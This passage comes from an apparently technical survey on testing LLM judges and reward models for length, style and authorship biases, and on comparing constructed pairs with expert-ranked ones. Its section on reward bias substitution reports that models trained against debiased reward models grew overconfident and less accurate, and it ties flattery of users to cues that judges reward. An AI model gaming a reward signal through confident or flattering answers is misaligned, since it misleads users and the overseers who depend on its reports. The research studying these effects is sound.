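To address that question, the second check used Qwen2.5-32B to paraphrase every answer, changing the vocabulary and sentence structure but keeping the meaning. When the six reward models judged the pairs again, their accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +0.8 points. This is good evidence that they weren't relying on particular phrases. It is weaker evidence about length or the number of sentences, which a faithful paraphrase may leave much as they were. Ma and colleagues could have settled this by retraining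 the two classifiers on the paraphrased texts. If the classifiers' accuracy had dropped to 50% while the judges' accuracy held steady, those style cues could not have explained the judges' scores.

The small changes also need some caution because the baseline is unclear. On the original texts, accuracies in this check differ from the main results for the same models by up to 6.5 points, three times the largest effect of paraphrasing. One Skywork model scores 62.0% in this check but averages 68.5% in the main results.

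There is better evidence that the intended order holds on the chosen criterion. When Gemini 3 Flash received the user's list of points, it ranked 97.8% to 99.1% of the pairs as intended, although the same model had written the answers. Without any information about the user, it ranked 72% to 76% as intended. Ma and colleagues say judges beat chance without that information because users' wishes overlap with general good sense. The style cue could also explain it, and their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

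### Predictors that never see the content

A stricter audit doesn't use the texts at all. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, examined EmoPrefer, a benchmark in which a judge watches a video clip and chooses the more accurate of two descriptions of the emotions in it. Seven models wrote the descriptions, and each pair came from two different models. The labels come from human annotators, not from making one text worse on purpose, but the same audit works on any pairs with a known order.

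Yang and colleagues fitted simple predictors that used only the lengths of the two descriptions, only the identities of the models that wrote them, or both. They compared these with judges built on 7-billion-parameter models, most of them trained on pairs from the benchmark. The scores below are weighted F1, which is usually close to accuracy. The second column covers pairs whose lengths differ by less than 15% of the longer one. The third covers the *counter-stereotypical* pairs, in which the annotator preferred the description from the model with the lower overall win rate.

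| Predictor or judge | All 1,625 pairs | 310 length-matched pairs | 552 counter-stereotypical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Source models only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Lengths and source models | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Text judge, trained | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Video and audio judge, trained | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
| Video and audio judge, untrained | 64.3 | 64.8 | 36.5 |

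The predictor given neither the video nor the text of either description did about as well as the judges given both. Length was a weak cue here, and matching lengths hardly changed the judges' scores. Which model wrote each description was a stronger cue. The seven models' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%, and always choosing the description from the model with the higher rate agreed with the annotator on 66% of pairs.

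A real judge does not receive the names of the source models, but it could easily recognise them. A classifier based on word frequencies identified the source of a description 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% by chance. On the counter-stereotypical pairs, the trained judges chose the usual winner 63% to 80% of the time. The untrained judge did so 64% of the time without being trained on any labels, so it presumably had some of the same preferences as the annotators.

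Mistaken labels may explain part of the low scores in the last column, because choosing pairs in which the label contradicts the usual winner also concentrates the annotators' mistakes. Only one person labelled each of these pairs. Suppose annotators mislabel 18% of pairs, and the usual winner really is better in 75%. The label then contradicts the usual winner in 34% of pairs, the share that Yang and colleagues found. But 40% of the labels in that group would be wrong, so even a perfect judge would score only 60% on it. The judges scored well below that, so mistaken labels alone probably do not explain the result.

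Yang and colleagues found that a judge can score about 66 on this benchmark without checking either description against the video. They don't claim that the labels are merely stylistic. Favoring the model that usually wins isn't always a fault, because some models may win often by describing emotions more accurately.

This audit is harder to run on pairs made with a weaker author. The label in these pairs depends only on the source, so a predictor given the source scores 100% and there are no counter-stereotypical pairs. Finding such pairs requires a ranking that doesn't depend on who wrote the text.

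### Matching lengths

Once an audit has found a cue, the simplest correction is to keep only the pairs without it. This assumes that the remaining pairs are typical of the whole set, which is often doubtful. If the better author usually writes more, the pairs of equal length are those in which that author was unusually brief or the weaker one unusually wordy. When the better author was brief, they may have left out some content, so the intended order could be wrong more often in the matched pairs than in the rest.

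Matching pairs by length can also leave very little data. Only 19% of the EmoPrefer pairs met the standard for similar length, as did only one of the 574 pairs in an earlier edition of the benchmark. When pairs are made by deleting a substantial passage, none will be similar in length unless the experimenter adds other text, which then needs its own check.

### Estimating the preference at equal length

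Statistical adjustment keeps all the pairs. Dubois and colleagues introduced the usual version for AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares chat models by their win rates. Let Δ be the length of text A minus the length of text B. A logistic regression then models the chance that the judge prefers A as

P(A preferred) = σ(β₀ + β₁Δ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) as before. The coefficient β₁ measures how strongly the verdict follows length. At Δ = 0 that term vanishes, so the estimated preference at equal length, called the *length-controlled win rate*, is σ(β₀).

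Suppose A is 100 words longer than B in 80% of the pairs and 100 words shorter in the other 20%. The judge prefers A in 70% of the first group and 40% of the second, so A's raw win rate is

0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.64.

The log-odds of preferring A are ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 in the first group and ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41 in the second. With Δ in hundreds of words, this gives two equations:

β₀ + β₁ = 0.85
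β₀ − β₁ = −0.41

Adding them gives β₀ = 0.22, and σ(0.22) is about 0.555. More than half of A's apparent 14-point lead over an even split came from A being the longer text more often.

*Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) applied this correction to a method that turns 20 preference pairs into written instructions for a model. The Python code the model wrote with the instructions beat the code it wrote without them in 71% of comparisons before the correction and 65% after it. A version of the model trained by DPO won 67% of comparisons on the same task before the correction and 73% after it, apparently because length had obscured part of its advantage.

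Krishnan and colleagues write that the correction never moved a win rate by more than six points, but their table includes a change from 61% to 70%. No correction changed the winner. Most of the win rates are based on 100 comparisons and are uncertain by about nine points either way, so the smaller shifts matter little.

The regression needs pairs with length differences on both sides of zero, or at least close to it. In *JudgmentBench*, the text meant to be better was nearly always longer, so estimating the preference at equal length would have been mostly extrapolation, which is why length inversion was needed. The regression also assumes that each extra word adds the same amount to the log-odds in every task.

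For pairs made by deletion, the corrected figure for equal length isn't meaningful, because the two texts are the same length only when nothing has been deleted and they are identical. If a judge responds only to the missing content and notices larger losses more often, its preference should approach 50% as the difference in length shrinks. A corrected figure of 50% therefore doesn't show that the judge was relying on length.

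### Separate scores for content and length

Another method changes the judge instead of adjusting its results. Yang and colleagues adapted one called ODIN, in which a shared language model feeds several small output layers, or heads. The score of a description d is the sum of three heads:

r(d) = r_C(d) + r_L(d) + r_G(d),

for content, length and source. Training rewards the total score for ranking pairs correctly and also adds a penalty:

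|ρ(r_C, ℓ)| + |ρ(r_C, π)| − ρ(r_L, ℓ) − ρ(r_G, π).

Here ρ is the correlation over a batch of training examples, ℓ is the description's length, and π is its source's win rate. The first two terms penalize correlation between the content head's score and either cue, and the last two reward correlation between the other heads' scores and those cues. Another term keeps the heads from using the same features. After training, the experimenter discards the length and source heads and ranks the texts by r_C alone.

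On EmoPrefer, a text judge trained without the penalty scored 61.3, while the content head scored 50.5, about the same as guessing. The version with video and audio fell from 58.2 to 46.2. It scored 58.4 on the counter-stereotypical pairs only because it had learned to slightly favour the usual loser, which is no better a basis for a verdict than favouring the usual winner.

These judges may have learned almost nothing except style. But the method assumes that quality is unrelated to length and source, and if they are related, the penalty removes some quality too. If one model describes emotions better than the rest, a head whose scores must not correlate with the source can't give that model higher scores for it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. A content head near chance therefore doesn't prove that the original judge ignored content.

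### When only one bias is removed

A judge may stop favouring long texts and still favour confident or flattering ones. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied what follows when such a judge goes on to train another model. They trained Llama 3.2 3B to write answers that a reward model scores highly, but subtracted a penalty for length:

adjusted score = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

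They set the penalty strength λ to 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs each. At the strongest penalty, answers averaged 170 tokens, compared with 204 without a penalty. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, where it answers factual questions in its own words, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right.

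Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues explain that reward models tend to treat hedging as a lack of confidence. A penalty on length also discourages hedging, and training then pushes the model towards confident answers. This is a plausible explanation for the rise in confidence, but the fall in accuracy may have a more direct cause, since a model trained to be brief has less room to work out an answer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

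Their mathematical analysis explains why a test on a fixed set of texts can miss such effects. Write the judge's score as a weighted sum of surface features φᵢ, such as length and confidence, plus a remainder:

score = g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + … + remainder.

The weights come from a regression on the test texts. Subtracting g₁φ₁, where φ₁ is length and g₁ is its weight, corrects the score for length bias. On the test texts, the corrected score has a weight of exactly zero on length, and its weights on the other features are unchanged. The correction passes any test of length bias on these texts because they determined how much to subtract. On other texts, such as those written to please the corrected judge, the weights can be quite different.

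Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from a fixed set of texts can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or goes too far, even if the experimenter knows the true quality of every text. Their proof uses four cases with identical test data that differ only in the model about to be trained, yet each case has a different outcome. The theorem concerns training against a judge, so it doesn't rule out using a fixed set of pairs to compare judges. But a judge that passes a length test could still be a poor one to train with.

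A correction can also fail on existing texts if it accounts only for the average bias. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method for removing the link between length and reward, using five reward models. Over all answers to the AlpacaEval questions, the average strength of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same question, however, the four strongest models gave higher rewards to shorter answers after the correction, and three of those correlations were stronger than the original ones. A judge of pairs compares only answers to the same task, so an experimenter should measure the bias among those answers.

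Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias. They recommend measuring at least length, confidence and flattery in the texts a model produces after training. Flattery is worth measuring because it can vary with length. In 14,375 replies to people whom other readers had judged to be at fault, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for model and prompt. A judge that has learned to score short texts higher might therefore also score flattering ones higher, although the length penalty in the training experiment had no clear effect on flattery.

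Bharadwaj and colleagues found a different kind of side effect when they retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always lost. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before retraining, the models had favored lists about as much as people did, and flattery less, so training against these features overcorrected.

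### When the longer text contains more

A longer text may be better because of what the extra words contain, so any correction for length can remove a real difference in quality. Suppose that in each pair of memos, one includes a relevant 100-word warning and the other leaves it out. A judge that awards one point for the warning and nothing for length ranks every pair correctly. But because only the longer memos contain the warning, a regression of score on length gives a slope of one point per 100 words. Subtracting that amount gives both memos the same score, so the correction turns every correct ranking into a tie.

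No calculation on these memos alone can distinguish the perfect judge from one that counts words, because both would give the same scores. An experimenter can answer the objection by making new texts in which length and content vary separately. If the experimenter replaces the warning with 100 words of padding, the perfect judge still prefers the memo with the warning, while the word counter has no preference. If the experimenter adds 100 words of padding to a complete memo, the word counter prefers the padded version and the perfect judge does not.

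The rewritten answers from Bharadwaj and colleagues form pairs of the second kind, since they were meant to add words without adding substance. The models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and often disagreed with people, so better content doesn't fully explain why they favor longer answers. But 60.1% is not far from an even split, and it doesn't justify treating every preference for a longer text as a bias.

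An experimenter who can't write new pairs should report both the raw and corrected figures. If they agree, the dispute about length doesn't matter for that comparison. If they differ widely, readers need to examine what the extra words add, because the corrected figure isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Asking the judge to name the flaw

Another approach leaves the texts unchanged and asks the judge to identify any error as well as give a verdict. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long worked answers in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Experts checked the correct answers and described or located the errors in the flawed ones. A judge saw one answer at a time, decided whether it was correct, and named any error it found. Another model then decided whether the judge had found the same error as the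 expert.

The table gives the best model's result on each task. The verdict score is F1 for recognising correct answers. The last column is the share of flawed answers in which the model named the right error. For law, Lojban and surgery, the model judged individual sentences.

| Material | Verdict (F1) | Right error named |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.937 | 80.4% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.799 | 69.1% |
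| Applying theorems | 0.872 | 87.4% |
| Arguments about computer programs | 0.970 | 76.8% |
| Law | 0.901 | 81.9% |
| Lojban | 0.903 | 86.6% |
| Surgery | 0.936 | 81.9% |

The two columns use different measures, so one can't simply subtract them. The apparent gap is largest for arguments about programs, at about 20 points, and zero for theorems. In the science set, half the answers are correct, so a judge that calls every answer correct gets an F1 of 0.667 without finding any errors. The best verdict score there, 0.799, is only 0.132 above that baseline.

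Comparing judges with each other avoids this problem. On the science questions, GPT-4o gave verdicts about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but was worse at naming the errors. The three would have scored about the same on a test that recorded only verdicts. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are out of date, but newer judges could differ in the same way.

Part of the shortfall in naming errors comes from the marking. A flawed answer can go wrong in several places, and two experts may describe the same mistake differently. To estimate this effect, Recchia and colleagues gave o3 the correct science answer alongside the flawed one and asked for the first error. Its answer matched the expert's only 78.5% of the time. The best judge working without the correct answer scored 69.1%, which is only modestly lower.

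The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. Any test that scored only verdicts would count these arguments as successes. The best model identified the fault in 40.1% of them, and human experts in 26.4%. The experts' low figure suggests that many of these cases have no single agreed fault, so neither percentage is a reliable measure of ability.

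Naming the flaw is especially useful with constructed pairs, because the experimenter knows what was removed or altered. If a judge finds the flaw in a share s of the pairs and guesses on the rest, its paired accuracy should be

s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2.

A judge that names the flaw in half the pairs should therefore rank 75% of them as intended. If it ranks 90% as intended, something else accounts for the other 15 points. It may be using length or style, or it may have noticed the flaw but described it too vaguely for the marker to recognise. Reading a sample of its explanations should help tell these apart.

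The experimenter should let the judge report only one or two flaws, so that it can't succeed by listing every possible fault, and should measure its false alarms on the clean version of each text, as in the experiment with clinical notes.

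## Built pairs compared with pairs ranked by experts

A judge that ranks constructed pairs well can find planted faults, but the faults in ordinary work may be of other kinds. Researchers can instead have experts rank unaltered texts. Two recent projects did this, one with AI safety research and the other with philosophical argument.

### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two research proposals an experienced safety researcher prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that no existing test covers. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1, a typical idea from a language model, to 5, the level of a full-time safety researcher. Four researchers independently scored each proposal,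 then discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and stated how confident they were.

In their first scores, researchers who hadn't discussed a pair of proposals with each other agreed on the better one 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. A model sorted 129 of the disagreements by cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the two researchers expected different things of the experiments or of future AI systems, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently.

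After the discussions, researchers who had not talked to each other agreed 68% of the time when one of them was strongly confident, but only 49% of the time across all levels of confidence. Baig and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92. Each pair's label is that one researcher's preference, and a single researcher supplied about 40% of the labels.

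### How to read the 77%

To estimate how well a human expert would do, the team compared each label with the scores of researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the researcher who set the label. Many pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. The team therefore drew one score for each proposal at random from the two researchers in the other discussion pair. For example, if the label comes from a researcher who gave the proposals 4 and 2, drawn scores of 3 and 2 agree with it, and drawn scores of 2 and 3 disagree. The team dropped comparisons where the drawn scores were equal.

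Agreement was 77% on 85 pairs, and the other seven produced only ties. Counting each of those seven as one half, as paired accuracy does, would give about 75%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The estimate also depends on which pairs the limit of ten removed, and it ranged from 70% to 82% when the team removed pairs at random instead.

The team calls the 77% expert accuracy, but it measures how often two fallible people agree. Suppose the labels and the other researchers' preferences are each right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

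a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77,

which gives a ≈ 0.87. About 13% of the labels would then be wrong, and a perfect judge would score 87%. The labels may well be better than that, since they come from confident researchers who saw a wide gap. If 95% of them are right, the other researchers are right about 80% of the time, and a perfect judge would score 95%. On either assumption, 77% is not the highest score a model could reach.

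The 77% figure is also for researchers who had discussed the proposals with a partner. Before the discussions, when a researcher was strongly confident and saw a two-point gap between proposals for different questions, other researchers agreed only 59% of the time. Those pairs were not the same as the final 92, but the 59% figure suggests that a lone expert on a first reading would do much worse than 77%.

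### What the filter does to difficulty

The pairs were very hard for models, even though the filter discards every pair that the researcher found close. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 41%. Each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so most of the scores can't be told apart from guessing.

Doubtful labels explain only part of this. Fable 5 scored about 64% on the 63 pairs where most comparisons with other researchers' scores supported the label, and 56% on the 16 pairs where most went against it.

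The team had generated 80 proposals for each question and kept three, partly by how closely they resembled projects that human researchers had proposed, which made the proposals more alike. Most of the 50 proposals in the test had a score of 2 or 3. Two such proposals can't be two points apart, so every pair includes one of the 14 or so with a score of 1, 4 or 5. A model that misjudges a few of these gets many pairs wrong. Without the four proposals that appear in the most pairs, the small model Haiku 4.5 fell from 56% to 40%, and the estimate for human experts fell to about 70%.

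Some of the models' errors also reflect different priorities. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, and the answers correlated with the researchers' labels at 0.36 to 0.51. But the models' preferences had little to do with novelty. They mostly followed the models' judgments of which project was more important, which barely predicted the labels (correlations of 0.07 to 0.23). If the novelty ratings are roughly normally distributed, a rule that picks the proposal rated more novel would rank between 65% and 72% of the pairs as labelled, which is better than Fable 5. That rule was chosen in hindsight and might do worse on new pairs. Still, it suggests that the models could often recognise novelty, which the researchers cared about, but gave it too little weight.

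The question printed with the proposals also misled the models. The instructions told both researchers and models to judge the ideas, not how closely they answered the question. But when both proposals answered the same question, the models often preferred the more direct answer. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five models on these pairs by 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs.

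### Critiques of philosophical arguments

Experts agree much more when they can assess a text from what is on the page. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected short arguments on subjects such as ethics, voting and AI risk, and critiques of those arguments, and rated each critique from 0 to 1. They reasoned that people who can't agree on whether a moral theory is true may still agree on whether an objection to it succeeds.

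One argument in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral duty from plain facts. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because that premise only reports what she believes. According to another critique, the second premise contains the moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Both critiques begin with nearly the same sentence and sound equally confident. Three raters gave the first critique an overall rating of 0 to 0.05 and the second 0.95 to 1, but Claude Opus 4 gave the first 0.9.

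The score for a judge takes account of how far apart two critiques are. If the expert ratings of two critiques of the same argument are rᵢ > rⱼ, the judge's loss is

- 0 if it rates critique i higher
- rᵢ − rⱼ if it rates critique j higher
- half of rᵢ − rⱼ if it rates them equally.

The *weighted pairwise ranking error* averages this loss over the pairs for each argument and then over the arguments. Putting two critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 in the wrong order therefore adds almost nothing to the error. Random ratings had an error of 0.173, and GPT-5, the best model in 2025, had 0.080.

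Four to six people rated a test set of up to 52 critiques separately and then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. Their first ratings had ranking errors of only 0.007 to 0.024 when measured against the average of everyone's final ratings. That average includes each rater's own final ratings, which makes the errors look smaller, but the contrast with the 53% agreement on research proposals is still large. Whether a proposal is good depends partly on how its experiments will turn out, which more careful reading can't settle.

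The Conceptual Reasoning Index is a combined score for how well models reason about such questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the dataset, with 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the critiques. Because the ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues expect the best possible judge to score about 85 out of 100. Epoch AI explains that this means a correlation of about 0.85 with the ratings.

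### Recognising a weak critique by its author

The way the researchers collected these critiques created cues to their quality, even though nobody made any of them worse on purpose. To find difficult cases, they had models write many critiques and chose from those on which the best model judges disagreed. They also added some that the judges had rated highly, whether or not they deserved it. As a result, models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak critiques, while the long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues warn that a judge could probably score well by picking up on such differences.

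The risk is greater for a judge that learns from these ratings. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a team trained Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, on a few hundred of the critiques. The model doesn't write out its reasoning. It assigns a probability p(d) to each digit d from 0 to 9, and its rating is the average

0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + … + 9·p(9).

The team trained the model to match a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, because a model rewarded only for a correct average could produce a middling rating by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9.

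The trained judge did better than the untrained one in all five splits of the data into training and test sets, and closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. It improved mostly on weak critiques. In one test set, the untrained judge scored 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower at 0.9 or higher, and did the same for 10% of the human-written ones rated that low. After training, both figures were zero.

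The judge could have produced this result by learning to assess arguments, but also by learning to give low ratings to the fluent, confident prose that models typically write. The 29% figure may also be high because the researchers chose some of the model-written critiques for having fooled other judges, although they consider this selection fairly weak.

### What the rewrites rule out

To separate the two explanations, the team had the judge rate rewritten critiques. A judge that had only learned the typical wording of weak critiques should lose its advantage on these. The trained judge kept its advantage over the untrained one, and it rated the rewritten critiques very close to the originals.

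Translations into Mandarin change the wording more thoroughly, and on these the trained judge did worse than the untrained one in two of the five test sets. The team suspected that training had stopped too early, so it repeated one of the five runs with twelve passes through the data instead of three. The ranking error was then 0.053 in English, compared with 0.111 for the untrained model, and 0.055 in Mandarin, compared with 0.098. A judge that depended on particular English phrases would be unlikely to do this well in Mandarin, but the team checked this on only one split of the data.

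The stability of the ratings is weaker evidence than it seems, because the untrained model, which had overrated many bad critiques by other models, also gave nearly the same ratings after the critiques were rewritten. Its bias evidently didn't depend on exact wording, so a judge can be insensitive to paraphrase and still respond to something other than the quality of the argument.

Like the paraphrases in *Personalized RewardBench*, these rewrites and translations probably kept each critique's approximate length, the number of points it made, and how vague or confident it was. Length is the most obvious candidate for a superficial cue, because the researchers' long critiques are nearly always strong. The team acknowledges that such cues could survive paraphrasing. It could look for them by giving the judge pairs in which both critiques come from models, or both from people, so that authorship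 no longer helps, and by calculating how often the longer critique is the better one. If the judge kept its advantage within each kind of author, and also when the weaker critique is longer, that advantage would be much harder to explain by style.

### The same models on both kinds of pair

A direct comparison would give the same judges constructed pairs and expert-ranked pairs on the same task. Results from three models come close to this, because these models judged both the legal answers in *JudgmentBench* and the proposals in TASTE. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote both sets of texts.

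| Judge | Legal answers, order set by the prompt | Research proposals, order set by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 41% |

Human experts show the opposite pattern. The lawyers matched the intended order only 66.9% of the time, while the estimate for safety researchers is 77%. Each test seems to favour the judges whose standards produced the labels, since a model's standard of excellent work determined the order of the legal answers and researchers' tastes determined the order of the proposals.

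The subjects also differ, so the drop of more than 30 points can't be attributed to the kind of pair alone. In TASTE, the models had to predict the score given by one anonymous researcher, though they did no better overall when they gave their own opinion. Length probably matters more, since the better legal answer was nearly always longer, while the proposals all shared one format and were roughly the same length. Still, models can score near 90% on built pairs and close to chance on pairs ranked by experts.

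Baig and colleagues also tested two kinds of built pairs on human judges, who were researchers. The judges compared proposals from the team's elaborate system of prompts with proposals from the same model without it, and with reworded proposals by human researchers. They preferred the elaborate system's proposals about half the time in both comparisons. This could mean that the system made no difference to quality, but the judges also agreed with each other only about half the time. The team attributes the results to noise, because the judges neither discussed their choices nor stated their confidence.

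That failure matters for anyone who wants experts to check a constructed order. Experts who do no better than chance will confirm about half the pairs, whether the intended order holds in all of them or in none. An experimenter therefore needs to check whether the experts agree with each other before using their verdicts to estimate the order error rate.

### Certainty, gap, cues and cost

Labels on constructed pairs are more certain than expert rankings when the question is narrow, such as which of two clinical notes records an allergy, but not always when the question is which note is better overall. Experts rank overall quality directly, which is usually what the user of a judge cares about, but their rankings are only as reliable as they are. Experts were fairly consistent on critiques of arguments, but on research proposals the team had to discard most of their judgements to get 77%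 agreement.

The experimenter can also choose the size of a planted fault, from a trivial detail to a decision the whole plan depends on. With ranked texts, the gap in quality depends on what the writers happened to produce. Many arguments in Cooper and colleagues' dataset had only one critique, or only bad ones, so those arguments add little to a test of ranking. Keeping only pairs with wide gaps also removes the close choices that a reviewer with several decent proposals has to make.

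Surface cues can get into pairs made by either method. Deletion makes the worse text shorter, and in the dataset of critiques the author's identity was an unintended cue. TASTE is better protected because one model wrote every proposal in the same format. Built pairs can also be limited to one author and one format, but *JudgmentBench* shows that this may not be enough. A cue-only baseline is worth calculating for both kinds of pairs.

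Of the resources needed to make the pairs, expert time differs most between the two methods. The TASTE researchers spent 90 minutes scoring the proposals for each group of five questions and another 60 minutes discussing them, or half an hour per question. With four researchers on each of 45 questions, that comes to 90 hours, or about an hour of expert time for each of the 92 pairs. Cooper and colleagues took 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique. Because each rating counts in several pairs, they could form 856 pairs from the roughly 950 critiques that Cooper had rated, which comes to perhaps 6 to 17 minutes per pair. To build a pair, a program can delete a passage in seconds, although an expert still has to check a sample of the results.

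### The case for each

The main argument for expert rankings is that the faults are real. A researcher who plants faults can plant only those they think of and can produce by editing. It is easy to remove a control experiment from a proposal, but much harder to edit the proposal so that it repeats work published last year or rests on a hunch that most specialists would expect to be wrong. Yet the TASTE researchers disagreed about these faults, among other things. Planted faults also tend to come one at a time in otherwise good texts. This can make a constructed test too hard as well as too easy, as with the judge that caught far more omissions in real clinical notes than in constructed ones.

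But an expert ranking doesn't show what is wrong with the lower-ranked text. When Fable 5 disagrees with a researcher about two proposals, it may have missed a flaw, or it may give less weight to novelty. If it prefers a plan from which somebody removed the only control experiment, the experimenter knows to look for the missing control in its explanation. The rankings also record opinions formed in about ten minutes per proposal. Nobody carried out the projects, so the rankings can't show which would have taught the field more.

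Expert rankings are least suitable for testing a judge that may be better than the experts. Suppose researchers rank one proposal above a sounder but duller one because they don't notice that the first proposal's experiment would give the same result whether or not its hypothesis is true. A judge that spots the flaw and reverses the ranking will be marked wrong. If an experimenter had planted the flaw, they would know that the judge was correct, even if every expert had missed it.
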